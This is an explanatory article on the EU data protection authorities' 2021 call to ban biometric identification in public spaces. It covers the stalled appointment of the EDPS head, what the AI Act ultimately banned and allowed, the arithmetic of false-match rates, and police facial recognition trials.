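# EU data protection authorities and the AI Act: the EDPS, the EDPB and the call to ban biometric identification in public

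## The two authorities, their leaders and the 2021 proposal

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) are the European Union's two data protection bodies. The EDPS is an independent authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPB brings together the EDPS and the national data protection authorities (DPAs) and ensures that they apply the law consistently. In June 2021 they jointly asked lawmakers to ban artificial intelligence (AI) that recognises people in public spaces. Lawmakers granted part of that request in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. They also made the EDPS the AI supervisor of the EU institutions.

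### The two bodies and the law they apply

The EU has three main data protection laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most use of personal data by companies and public bodies in the member states. Regulation 2018/1725, or EUDPR, sets closely matching rules for the EU's institutions, bodies and agencies. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED) covers police and criminal justice authorities, and member states implement it through their own laws. For example, a supermarket that scans faces must comply with the GDPR, while a police force that does so must comply with its country's version of the LED.

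One person, the Supervisor, heads the EDPS. The office audits EU institutions, investigates complaints against them, and can order them to change or stop what they do with personal data. It oversees close to 80 EU entities, according to Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted in *Six months without a new EU privacy chief* (Kroet, 2025). The power to fine technology companies belongs to the national DPAs, not the EDPS. In its best-known recent case, the EDPS found in March 2024 that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had broken the EUDPR through its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission then revised its contract and technical measures, and the EDPS closed the case in 2025.

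The EDPS also advises on new legislation. In 2025 it answered 145 requests for advice, almost 50% more than the year before, as Wiewiórowski told Parliament in *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It responded with 31 opinions, 78 formal comments and 36 informal ones.

The EDPB began work in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. It issues guidelines and can settle disputes between DPAs with binding decisions. It does not supervise companies, so a person with a complaint about a face recognition app takes it to a national DPA. The members elect a chair from among themselves by simple majority for a five-year term, renewable once (EDPB, 2023).

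Joint Opinion 5/2021, which called for the ban, was advice that the EDPS and the EDPB gave together. The Commission must consult the EDPS after adopting a legislative proposal that affects data protection. Under Article 42(2) of the EUDPR, it may also consult the EDPB if the proposal is particularly important for people's rights and freedoms. The two bodies then coordinate their work and normally have eight weeks to issue a joint opinion. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, are free to disregard it.

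### The three leaders

Wojciech Wiewiórowski has been Supervisor since December 2019. A specialist in information technology law, he ran the computerisation department of Poland's interior ministry and, from 2010 to 2014, the Polish data protection authority. He became assistant supervisor in December 2014 and acting head when the Supervisor, Giovanni Buttarelli, died in August 2019, according to his EDPS biography, *Wojciech Wiewiórowski*. Parliament and the Council confirmed his appointment as Supervisor on 5 December 2019. The EDPS announced in *Wojciech Wiewiórowski to serve as European Data Protection Supervisor from 2019-2024* (2019) that he already planned to give advice on AI, biometrics and facial recognition, among other subjects.

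Andrea Jelinek, head of the Austrian data protection authority, was the EDPB's first chair, from May 2018 to 25 May 2023. Her term covered all of the Commission's work on the AI Act proposal and most of the negotiations that followed. She and Wiewiórowski jointly presented the 2021 call for a ban.

Anu Talus succeeded her on the day the term ended, with 19 votes out of 27 after two rounds, according to the EDPB's *Anu Talus elected new Chair of the European Data Protection Board* (2023). Talus has led the Finnish DPA since autumn 2020. Before that, she spent over ten years at Finland's justice ministry, where she represented the government in the GDPR negotiations and led the regulation's implementation in Finland, according to the EDPB's *Biography Anu Talus, Chair European Data Protection Board*. Under Talus, the EDPB issued an opinion in December 2024 on using personal data to develop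 AI models. She was still chair in late November 2026, when she was the guest of the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities.

### The dispute over the Supervisor's post

Wiewiórowski's five-year term ended on 5 December 2024. Two years later Parliament and the Council had neither reappointed him nor agreed on anyone else.

After a public call for candidates for European Data Protection Supervisor, a selection board shortlists applicants and the Commission adopts the list. Parliament and the Council then hold separate hearings and must agree on the appointment. The EUDPR calls for a person "whose independence is beyond doubt" with solid experience in data protection, gained for example at a national DPA. A sitting Supervisor may stand again.

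The Commission was late with its shortlist of four candidates, so Parliament did not hear them until 16 January 2025, as Linkomies reported in *Appointment of the next EDPS is delayed*. Parliament's civil liberties committee ranked them by secret ballot the same day. Bruno Gencarelli, a long-serving Commission official, received 32 votes, and François Pellegrini, a computer scientist and former vice-president of the French DPA, 30. Wiewiórowski came third with 26, ahead of Anna Pouliou, data protection officer at the physics laboratory CERN, with 11. The figures come from the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*.

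The German technology outlet heise reported in *Too critical?* that the centre-right European People's Party backed Gencarelli, apparently with support from members further to the right, while Liberals, Greens and the Left backed Pellegrini. It offered contrasting explanations for why the incumbent, Wiewiórowski, lost. He had fought the Commission over Microsoft 365 and gone to court over the data powers of Europol, the EU police agency. But liberal and left-wing members found him too mild on other surveillance questions, such as an agreement to share air passengers' data with Canada, and some of his own staff reportedly felt thwarted.

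The member states' ambassadors instead put Wiewiórowski first and Gencarelli second, as Bonini (2025) reported in *EU Council chooses Wiewiórowski over Gencarelli for European privacy guarantor role*. Poland held the Council's rotating presidency at the time, but because the Council's candidate was Polish, the next three presidencies (Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland) took over the talks. Two rounds of negotiation failed. Parliament and the Council voted again on 7 and 8 April 2025, with the same results, according to Stieffatre in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment*. That summer, the Council's secretariat refused a request for the Council's vote figures. Officials wrote that publishing them would reduce the chances of completing the procedure, in a reply reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Public access to documents* (2025). Denmark hoped to settle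 the matter by the end of 2025, but in November the two sides had not scheduled a meeting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Denmark aims to break EU privacy chief deadlock before year's end*.

Critics objected to Gencarelli because he came from the Commission, whose conduct the Supervisor has to investigate. He had spent 12 years there in management posts on data protection, whereas all three Supervisors to date had come from national authorities. In March 2025 a think tank, the Centre for AI & Digital Humanism, and a group of privacy academics wrote to the presidents of Parliament and the Commission that appointing him would violate the "complete independence" that the law guarantees. In June three privacy experts, Farrell, Korff and Brown, complained in their *Open letter to European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2025) that the Commission had published neither its selection criteria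 nor the names of the selection committee. They pointed out that court cases were pending between the EDPS and the Commission, and that Gencarelli had had no break between his Commission job and his candidacy. They also repeated allegations of discrimination they had heard, and asked the Commission to redo the selection from the shortlisting stage.

Gencarelli had answered the point about independence at the January hearing. He argued that a person can hold different roles and serve each one loyally, and told the committee that Winston Churchill, on becoming prime minister, turned down a request he himself had made days earlier as a minister. The Commission said in a reply printed in Computer Weekly's *European Commission accused of rigging data watchdog appointment* that it had followed its rules for selecting senior officials, judged on merit alone, and found no conflict of interest.

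The critics' concern about appearances is serious, because a Supervisor who had just left the Commission would have inherited ongoing disputes with it. Their legal claim is less certain, because the EUDPR does not explicitly exclude Commission officials and mentions experience at a national DPA only as an example of a suitable background. The shortlist also included the incumbent, whom the member states then preferred, which weakens the charge that the Commission had fixed the outcome in advance.

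In August 2025 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints of maladministration against EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's failure to answer a June letter about a possible conflict of interest. The inquiry covered only the missing reply, and she never ruled on the underlying issues. She gave the Commission until 12 September to reply or say when it would, as Kroet reported in *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission's silence on EU privacy chief*. The European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* lists three more cases, opened on 19 December 2025 against the Commission, Parliament and the Council, about unanswered letters on the selection. Parliament settled its case in February 2026.

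Wiewiórowski has stayed in office throughout. The Commission said that no deadline applies and that the current Supervisor "stays in place until the new one is appointed" (quoted in Kroet, 2025, *Selection process for EU privacy chief triggers complaints to ombudsman*). Presenting his annual report in May 2026, Wiewiórowski spoke of "yet another year of this prolonged term", and the EDPS (2026) described the selection as "still ongoing". The EDPS website still listed him as Supervisor on 3 December 2026.

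The delay has not visibly slowed the office, which handled a record number of consultations in 2025. Any harm has been to its standing. In January 2026, a senior EDPS official said the choice mattered for the authority's "stability and authority" (Newman, 2026, *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed*). Kelber (2026), Germany's former federal data protection commissioner, wrote in October that leaving a Supervisor in a caretaker role for two years damages independent authorities. German law had capped his own caretaker period at six months. The arrangement is also awkward because Wiewiórowski oversees and advises the two institutions that will decide whether he keeps the job.

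### From the 2020 White Paper to the April 2021 proposal

The two bodies became involved with AI legislation at the start of Wiewiórowski's term and focused mainly on remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, gait, voice or other bodily data with a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the owner takes part and the phone only compares the face with the one it has stored.

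Real-time identification happens live or almost live. For example, a camera at a railway station compares each passing face with a police watchlist and alerts an officer to any match while the person is still on the platform. Post identification happens later, from recordings. The day after a theft, for instance, a detective runs a shop's security footage against a database of photographs to identify the thief.

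In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a policy document that prepares for legislation. It proposed to treat remote biometric identification as high-risk in every case, but did not propose a ban. It also announced a public debate on the circumstances, if any, that could justify using the technology in public places.

The EDPS replied in June 2020 with Opinion 4/2020, which supported an EU-wide moratorium on automated recognition of human features in public spaces. The moratorium was to cover faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals. It was to last until an informed democratic debate had taken place and the EU and its member states had safeguards in place, including a comprehensive legal framework to guarantee that each use was proportionate. This was a weaker demand than the one made in 2021, because it left open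 the possibility that some uses would eventually go ahead. The EDPS had not yet argued that no safeguard could make such uses acceptable. In the opinion, the EDPS also asked for a finer classification of risks than the Commission had sketched, and for rules that would bind the EU institutions as well as the member states.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, presented on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a short list of practices and allow high-risk systems if their providers and users met duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems would face light duties or none.

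Live police identification was on the list of illegal practices, but with exceptions. Police could still use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces where this was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
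- to find or identify a suspect in one of the 32 types of offence on the European arrest warrant list, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

Each member state would decide whether to allow these uses. If it allowed them, police would need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, although in urgent cases they could start without it and request it afterwards.

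The limits of the prohibition mattered as much as its exceptions. It applied only to live use by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, so it did not cover the detective with the shop footage or a private company that scanned faces at the door of a stadium. Both would have been using high-risk systems, which was legal under the AI Act as long as they met the attached duties, though data protection law would still have applied to them.

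Two days after the proposal appeared, the EDPS welcomed it overall but regretted that the Commission had not taken up its earlier call for a moratorium. The EDPS also said that remote biometric identification in public spaces needed a stricter approach. By then the Commission had asked the EDPS and the EDPB for a joint opinion.

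## The 2021 call for a ban and the case against it

The EDPB and the EDPS answered the Commission on 18 June 2021 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They commented on the whole proposal, including who should supervise AI, but used the headline of their press release to call for a ban on using AI to recognise people in public spaces. This went further than the moratorium the EDPS had proposed a year earlier.

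### What the two bodies asked for

The ban was to cover any use of AI to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". The features were those on the EDPS's 2020 list, from faces and gait to keystrokes. The request went well beyond the Commission's prohibition:

| | Commission's proposal (April 2021) | Joint opinion (June 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not identify people | Law enforcement | Anyone, including private companies |
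| Timing | Live only | Live or from recordings |
| Place | Publicly accessible physical spaces | The same, plus large-scale identification online |
| Exceptions | Three purposes | None |

The joint opinion's ban would have made it illegal for a detective to run shop footage against a database, for a company to scan faces at a stadium door, and for a website to identify strangers by comparing their photographs with millions of social media profiles. The Commission had left online spaces out of its own proposed ban because they are not physical places, according to the proposal's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*.

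Taken literally, the request would also have stopped travellers from unlocking their phones with their faces on a station platform. The two bodies almost certainly did not mean this, since the surrounding paragraphs concern remote identification. Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* reports that Xabier Lareo of the EDPS told an industry workshop in November 2021 that he happily used biometrics on his own phone and that the office did not oppose every type. Still, the sentence was too broad for lawmakers to copy into the AI Act unchanged.

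The two bodies also asked for bans on four other practices:

- **Biometric categorisation**, which means sorting people into groups from their bodily data. The ban would cover groups based on ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which EU law forbids discrimination.
- **Emotion recognition**, which means inferring a person's emotions or intentions from bodily data. They would have allowed it for specified health or research purposes, with safeguards.
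- **Predicting individuals' offending.** This covered police systems that estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime, for example from personality traits or past behaviour.
- **Social scoring**, which means rating people by their behaviour or character. The Commission wanted to ban it only when public authorities did it or had it done for them. The two bodies wanted to ban it for companies too, and named social media and cloud providers.

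The EDPB and the EDPS objected to crime prediction on grounds of human dignity, because a computer would classify people by their future behaviour regardless of their free will. The European Commission had considered banning crime prediction tools but rejected the idea, arguing in its impact assessment of April 2021 that they could be beneficial if they were transparent, accurate and under meaningful human oversight. Its position on emotion recognition was harder to defend, because it left such systems legal even though the same document recorded "serious doubts" about their scientific basis.

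### The argument for a ban

European courts apply a two-part test when a measure interferes with a fundamental right such as privacy or freedom of assembly. The measure must be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would achieve the same aim, and proportionate, meaning that its benefit outweighs its harm. Suppose police scan every face in a station to catch a bicycle thief. The scan is unnecessary if they could have traced him through a ticket bought in his own name. It is disproportionate because thousands of people lose some privacy to help solve one bicycle theft. The EDPB and EDPS wrote that they could not see how remote biometric identification in public spaces would pass this test.

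The two bodies began with the number of people involved. To find one person on a watchlist, a camera has to measure the face of everyone who passes, and nearly all of them have given the police no reason for suspicion. They gave the example of passengers in airports and train stations, and added that police would have to meet their data protection duties towards every passenger, not just the suspects.

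That is difficult in practice. Data protection law entitles people to know who is using their data and, within limits, to see it or have it deleted. But cameras scan faces from a distance, and many people never notice. Lareo argued that no one can expect every visitor to a city to check a website beforehand, and called the problem "most likely impossible to solve". London's police put up signs where they scan, as a photograph in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* shows. People who see the signs know about the cameras, but those who have to pass them to catch a train have little choice about being scanned.

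People in a crowd also expect to be anonymous. The two bodies argued that remote identification would irreversibly end this expectation and discourage people from speaking, gathering and moving freely. Someone might stay away from a demonstration, for example, for fear that the police would record their name. In *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI*, Jelinek and Wiewiórowski jointly said that the technology meant "the end of anonymity" in public places and might call into question the "essence" of people's rights. This is a stronger objection than disproportionality, because under EU law no public benefit can justify a measure that destroys the essence of a right. They called for a precautionary approach that started from a general ban.

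The two bodies offered no measurements of this deterrent effect, but the Commission largely agreed with them. In recital 18 of its proposal, it accepted that live identification by police could create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly dissuade people from assembling.

The Commission considered live identification more dangerous than identification from recordings because officers act on a live match at once, with little chance to check it. The EDPB and the EDPS replied that police who film a protest and identify the crowd afterwards deter protesters just as much. They also complained that the proposal defined post identification by a "significant delay" without specifying its length, although a mass system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. A delay gives police time to correct a mistake, but it does not protect a protester they have identified correctly. The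 issue has since become more pressing because German police now identify people from images far more often, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026).

The EDPS and the EDPB made the same argument about purpose. A private security firm that scans a shopping street collects the same data from the same people as the police would, so the two bodies saw the same threat to privacy.

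Finally, they predicted that the exception for suspects would defeat the ban, because there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the system continuously. Ni Loideain (2021), a legal scholar, also described the permitted purposes as broadly defined. The Commission's draft partly addressed this by requiring each use to have its own authorisation and to be limited in time and place. But it did not cap the number of authorisations, and police in a large city can always name people suspected of one of the 32 types of offence. The prediction is much less convincing for missing children and imminent attacks, which are rare and brief.

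### What error rates change

Suppose that 100,000 travellers pass through a station each day, that 20 of them are on a police watchlist, and that the system wrongly matches 0.1% of the others. It then flags about 100 innocent people a day and at most 20 wanted ones. At least 83% of alerts are false, even though the system correctly clears 99.9% of innocent travellers, because innocent travellers outnumber wanted ones by about 5,000 to one.

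The same system can therefore look very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on how its error rate is calculated. Fortune (2020) reported that London's Metropolitan Police put its false positive rate at 0.1%, while an independent evaluation had found the system 81% inaccurate. The police calculated errors as a share of all faces scanned, while the evaluators calculated them as a share of alerts.

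A false match rate of 0.1% is realistic for older systems. EUCPN's *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool* reports that German police called this rate manageable after a test at Mainz central station, but only if a person checked each match. Without those checks, about 23 people a day would have faced police measures by mistake. The rate was 0.3% in a 2017 test at Berlin's Südkreuz station. DW's *Facial recognition surveillance test extended* quotes a privacy campaigner who called that rate "catastrophic". Thomas de Maizière, then Germany's interior minister, replied that conventional police work is fallible too, DW reported.

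Newer systems do far better. The Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, according to the BBC. At the illustrative station, the three rates would have these effects:

| False-match rate | Innocent people flagged per day | Correct matches per day, at most | Share of alerts that are correct, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
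| 0.3% | About 300 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.0003% | About 0.3 (one every three days) | 20 | 99% |

At the London rate, false alerts are no longer a strong argument for a total ban. Operators can also lower the rate by requiring a closer match, although the system then misses more wanted people. It is still unclear whether the errors fall evenly across ethnic groups. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were from black ethnic backgrounds. The police called the imbalance statistically insignificant, but ten cases are also too few to show that the system treats everyone equally.

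Better accuracy does not answer most of the two bodies' other objections. To find 20 people, the station still scans 99,980 others, struggles to inform them, and ends their anonymity. A protester has more to fear from a system that makes no mistakes, because it would reliably identify them. Lareo warned against judging the technology by its accuracy, because necessity and proportionality come first. But fewer errors do affect proportionality, since they reduce the harm that police have to justify.

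The benefit depends on how many wanted people walk past. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). This was an interim result, and in August the force extended the trial to the Underground and prolonged it until November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

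### The case for exceptions

The Commission had considered a total ban before it published its proposal. In the impact assessment, it objected that a ban would rule out justified uses, such as responding to an imminent terrorist threat, or identifying people behind certain serious crimes when there was clear evidence that the crimes were likely to happen at a particular place and time. It also rejected regulating the technology like any other high-risk system, because authorities could then abuse it arbitrarily. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, called any use that tracks many people at once "highly risky" (The Portugal News, 2021). Lawmakers later kept the basic design of a ban with three exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrowly tailored.

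Under the Commission's plan, safeguards would keep the exceptions narrow. If a child disappeared at a fair, for example, police could ask a judge to let them compare faces at the town's two stations with the child's photograph for six hours. They would have to show that the search was strictly necessary, limit its time and place, and use a watchlist suited to the case.

The weak point was the rule that let police start in urgent cases and seek authorisation afterwards. The civil liberties network Liberties objected that police could use it to avoid the judge. The Commission limited the rule to cases where it was objectively impossible to obtain authorisation in time. But child abductions and imminent attacks are often urgent, so police would tend to act without prior authorisation in the cases that best justify the exceptions, and a judge who refused it afterwards could not undo the scan.

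When the Commission consulted the public on its 2020 White Paper, 28% of respondents supported a general ban on biometric identification in public, including 55.4% of those who answered as citizens. Almost half of all respondents preferred specific rules or conditions, and only 6.2% thought no further rules were needed. Respondents were self-selected, so the figures do not measure public opinion as a whole. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark told the Commission that important security reasons might justify the technology under strict conditions.

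Some governments thought that even the Commission's partial ban went too far. Portugal, which then chaired the Council, circulated a note on 31 May 2021, before the joint opinion appeared. *Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the EU, 2021), as the note was titled, questioned whether it was proportionate to ban live identification by police when others could still use it under the GDPR's exceptions. Portugal wanted the ban's exceptions to fit realistic situations, such as the search for a missing child, and warned that the conditions might not be workable. It argued that police needed modern tools because criminals "do not follow any type of restrictions".

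Police forces cite arrests in defence of the technology. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. In Croydon, in south London, the force mounted cameras on street furniture for six months and arrested more than 170 people, some of them wanted for kidnap or rape. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports a 10.5% fall in local crime. The arrests are good evidence that the technology finds wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because a comparison with the previous year cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other causes.

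The London figures also bear out the prediction in the EDPB and EDPS's joint opinion that there would be enough suspects to keep the cameras in use. British police work outside the AI Act, but their results show what happens when identification becomes routine. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that they scanned almost half a million people in Croydon, or nearly 3,000 for each arrest.

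### Whether a total ban would be proportionate

Portugal's complaint about unequal treatment does not by itself support exceptions for police. The EDPB and the EDPS had noticed the same inconsistency and wanted to remove it by banning private use as well. The point about criminals is too broad, since it would count equally against search warrants.

The case of a missing child is a much stronger argument against the ban. States have a duty to protect life, and a total ban would forbid a six-hour biometric search for an abducted child even if a judge found that nothing less intrusive could work. The EDPB and the EDPS concluded that the practice as a whole could not meet the test of necessity and proportionality. They did not examine such a search separately, and they described their opinion as a preliminary analysis.

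Lareo opposed even these uses because European police already do well without the technology, citing the region's relatively low crime rate. But a low crime rate does not help police find a particular child. He also argued that remote identification, like research on human embryos, is undesirable whatever its benefits. Several member states allow embryo research under conditions, so the comparison could equally support strict regulation.

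His warning about mission creep is more persuasive. Once a city has installed cameras and software to find missing children, it can add shoplifters to the watchlist with almost no extra effort. A total ban removes the temptation to do so and is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on thousands of separate judgments about necessity.

Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's information commissioner, declined to call for a ban, according to Computer Weekly's *EU regulators call for ban on biometrics in public spaces*. She instead required organisations to justify each use as fair, necessary and proportionate. None of the organisations her office had investigated could fully do so. Her findings suggest that a case-by-case test would rule out many uses if regulators applied it strictly, but also that organisations go ahead without passing it.

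The case for a ban is therefore strongest against routine searches for suspects, private scanning and the mass identification of protesters. The two bodies did not prove the case for a ban in rare emergencies, although their worry about permanent infrastructure applies there too. Police can reduce that risk by bringing the equipment only when they need it. London's police usually work from vans, but in Croydon they fixed the cameras in place.

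## What the AI Act banned and what it allowed

The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022. It kept the Commission's approach to police use of live biometric identification but extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. Parliament came much closer to what the EDPB and the EDPS had asked for. On 14 June 2023 it voted, by 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, to ban anyone from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, without exceptions. Its text would still have let police search recordings for a suspect in a serious crime, but only with a judge's prior authorisation.

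National governments wanted more freedom for their police. By November 2023, Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live use of biometric identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* cites an investigation that found France had pushed hardest for the police and national security exemptions, with support from Italy, Hungary, Sweden and five other countries.

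In October 2023, shortly before the final round of talks, the EDPS issued Opinion 44/2023, which repeated the 2021 call for bans but dealt mostly with the EDPS's own future role as AI supervisor. According to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks and dropped Parliament's full ban. Parliament approved the result in March 2024.

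### Live identification by the police

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current wording. Publicly accessible spaces include private property such as a shopping mall or a ticketed stadium, but not websites. The ban also applies to a security firm that scans faces on behalf of the police. Companies may still develop and sell these systems because the ban covers only their use.

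Lawmakers kept the Commission's three exceptions, which let police search for victims and missing persons, prevent imminent threats, and find suspects, but changed their limits. Police may now search only for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for any missing person. A terrorist threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. The exception for suspects covers 16 types of offence, such as murder, rape or terrorism, down from 32, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three.

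None of these exceptions works automatically. Under Article 5(2) to (7), a police force has to go through several steps:

1. Its country must have passed a law that allows live identification and specifies for which purposes and offences. A country may also refuse altogether, or adopt stricter rules.
2. The force must assess the impact on fundamental rights. It describes how long and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they might suffer and how people will oversee the system. It must also register the system in an EU database.
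3. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise each use in advance. The authorisation has to limit the time, the area and the people concerned to what is strictly necessary.
4. The force must notify each use to the market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems in use, and to the national DPA.

In urgent cases, police who start a biometric search without authorisation must now request it within 24 hours and explain why they could not ask earlier. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, though they may keep material that they acquired lawfully under another law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. Registration can also wait in an emergency, but the AI Act contains no such exception for the rights assessment, so a force that has never prepared one cannot start a search, even when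 a child has just disappeared.

The EDPB and the EDPS had predicted that there would always be enough suspects to keep the cameras running. Article 5(2) partly addresses this concern by allowing police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", which rules out a general watchlist of everyone they would like to find. The Future of Privacy Forum notes an exception for terrorist threats, where police may not yet know whom they are looking for. However, lawmakers did not limit the number of authorisations.

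DPAs learn of each use, but the AI Act does not require their consent. They and the market surveillance authorities report annually to the Commission, which publishes aggregate figures, including how many requests judges granted or refused.

### Identification from recordings

The AI Act allows post identification but treats it as high-risk, with special rules for the police in Article 26(10). When police search for a particular suspect or convicted offender, they must obtain authorisation beforehand or request it within 48 hours. The authority that grants it need not be independent in the way Article 5 requires, as long as a court can review its decision. The offence can be any crime, regardless of the sentence it carries.

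Police do not need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". A detective with footage of a shop theft can therefore run the thief's face against a database without authorisation. This is probably the most common police use of the technology, so the exemption removes much of the judicial control that the same paragraph of the Act creates.

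Article 26(10) also prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police must document each use and report annually to the market surveillance authority and the DPA. These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them along with the other high-risk duties.

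*How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argued that post identification was effectively banned until states adapted their laws. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. Article 5 explicitly makes live identification depend on a national law, while Article 26(10), on post identification, contains no such condition. Police still need a legal basis under data protection law, but that was true before the AI Act.

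The boundary between live and later identification also remains vague. Lawmakers kept the phrase "significant delay", which the two bodies had criticised, and added that real-time identification includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. They did not define either delay in minutes or hours.

### Private use and the other bans

The ban does not cover biometric scanning that companies do for their own purposes. These companies must comply with the GDPR now and with the AI Act's high-risk duties once those apply. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A football club, for example, can ask season-ticket holders for consent, but it cannot ask everyone who walks past its cameras.

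DPAs have enforced these limits against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from photographs collected online. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch authority rejected the argument that other people's interest in fighting crime could justify the company's use of biometric data, and that Italy's authority found breaches of fairness and transparency. Both imposed large fines. The AI Act now bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security footage to build facial recognition databases.

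The table compares what the EDPB and EDPS requested with the current law.

| Practice | Requested in 2021 | Current AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for law enforcement only, with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | Ban for everyone | Legal but high-risk; no untargeted police searches once the postponed rules apply |
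| Private use | Same ban as for police, plus large-scale identification online | Legal but high-risk, subject to the GDPR; ban on untargeted scraping for face databases |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban for ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation and other grounds of discrimination | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation; exemption for law enforcement |
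| Emotion recognition | Ban except for health and research | Ban only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Crime prediction | Ban on police assessments of a person's risk of offending | Ban only if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Social scoring | Ban on every type, public or private | Ban for public and private bodies if people suffer unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or treatment in an unrelated context |

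The EDPS and the EDPB came closest to their goal on social scoring, where the ban now includes companies. The Act falls far short of what they wanted on emotion recognition. Article 5 bars employers from using software to judge whether staff are bored, but it does not stop police from using similar software to judge whether a suspect is lying. The word "solely" narrows the ban on crime prediction, so police may still use tools that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

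### One demonstration, two sets of rules

If 20,000 people march through a capital, the police may not scan the crowd live to list the participants or to fine people for blocking traffic, because neither is one of the three permitted purposes. If they have good evidence that a man wanted for murder will join the march, they can ask a judge to authorise a live search for him, provided that national law allows it. The search would have to be limited to him, although the cameras would still measure all 20,000 faces.

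The next day, the police review their recordings. Once Article 26(10) applies, the rules will depend on what they are looking for:

- **A marcher whom the footage shows setting fire to a car.** Police may run the face against a database without authorisation, because this is the initial identification of a suspect.
- **A known suspect whose movements they want to trace through hours of footage.** They must request authorisation within 48 hours.
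- **Everyone who took part.** They may not do this without a link to a crime or one of the other permitted grounds.

The last rule offers less protection if the authorities have banned the march and national law makes attendance a crime, because the police can then link every face in the footage to an offence. They would still have to argue that identifying thousands of people was "strictly necessary" for investigating a specific crime, and a court might well reject that argument.

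The AI Act's exemption for systems used exclusively for national security is another possible way around the rules. Critics fear that governments could invoke it to monitor climate protests. Because the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose, police should not be able to claim it for cameras that they also use against ordinary crime.

### What data protection law adds

The AI Act leaves data protection law in force, which gives the authorities a second way to limit biometrics. This matters less for live police identification, where the AI Act takes precedence over the LED's rules on biometric data, according to recital 38. For identification from recordings, Article 10 of the LED remains the main safeguard until the postponed rules apply. It allows police to use biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary, with appropriate safeguards and, in most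 cases, on the basis of a specific law.

The EDPB explained these conditions in Guidelines 05/2022 on facial recognition by law enforcement, which it finalised in April 2023. In its view, a national law that merely repeats Article 10 is not precise enough, because people cannot tell from it when the police may scan them. The EDPB also said that people who post a photograph online do not thereby make their biometric data public, because they have not published the mathematical template that software extracts from the photograph. On this reading, police cannot freely use social media photographs as a facial recognition database. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the DPAs that wrote them also supervise the police in most countries. The EDPB repeated its call for a ban in the guidelines.

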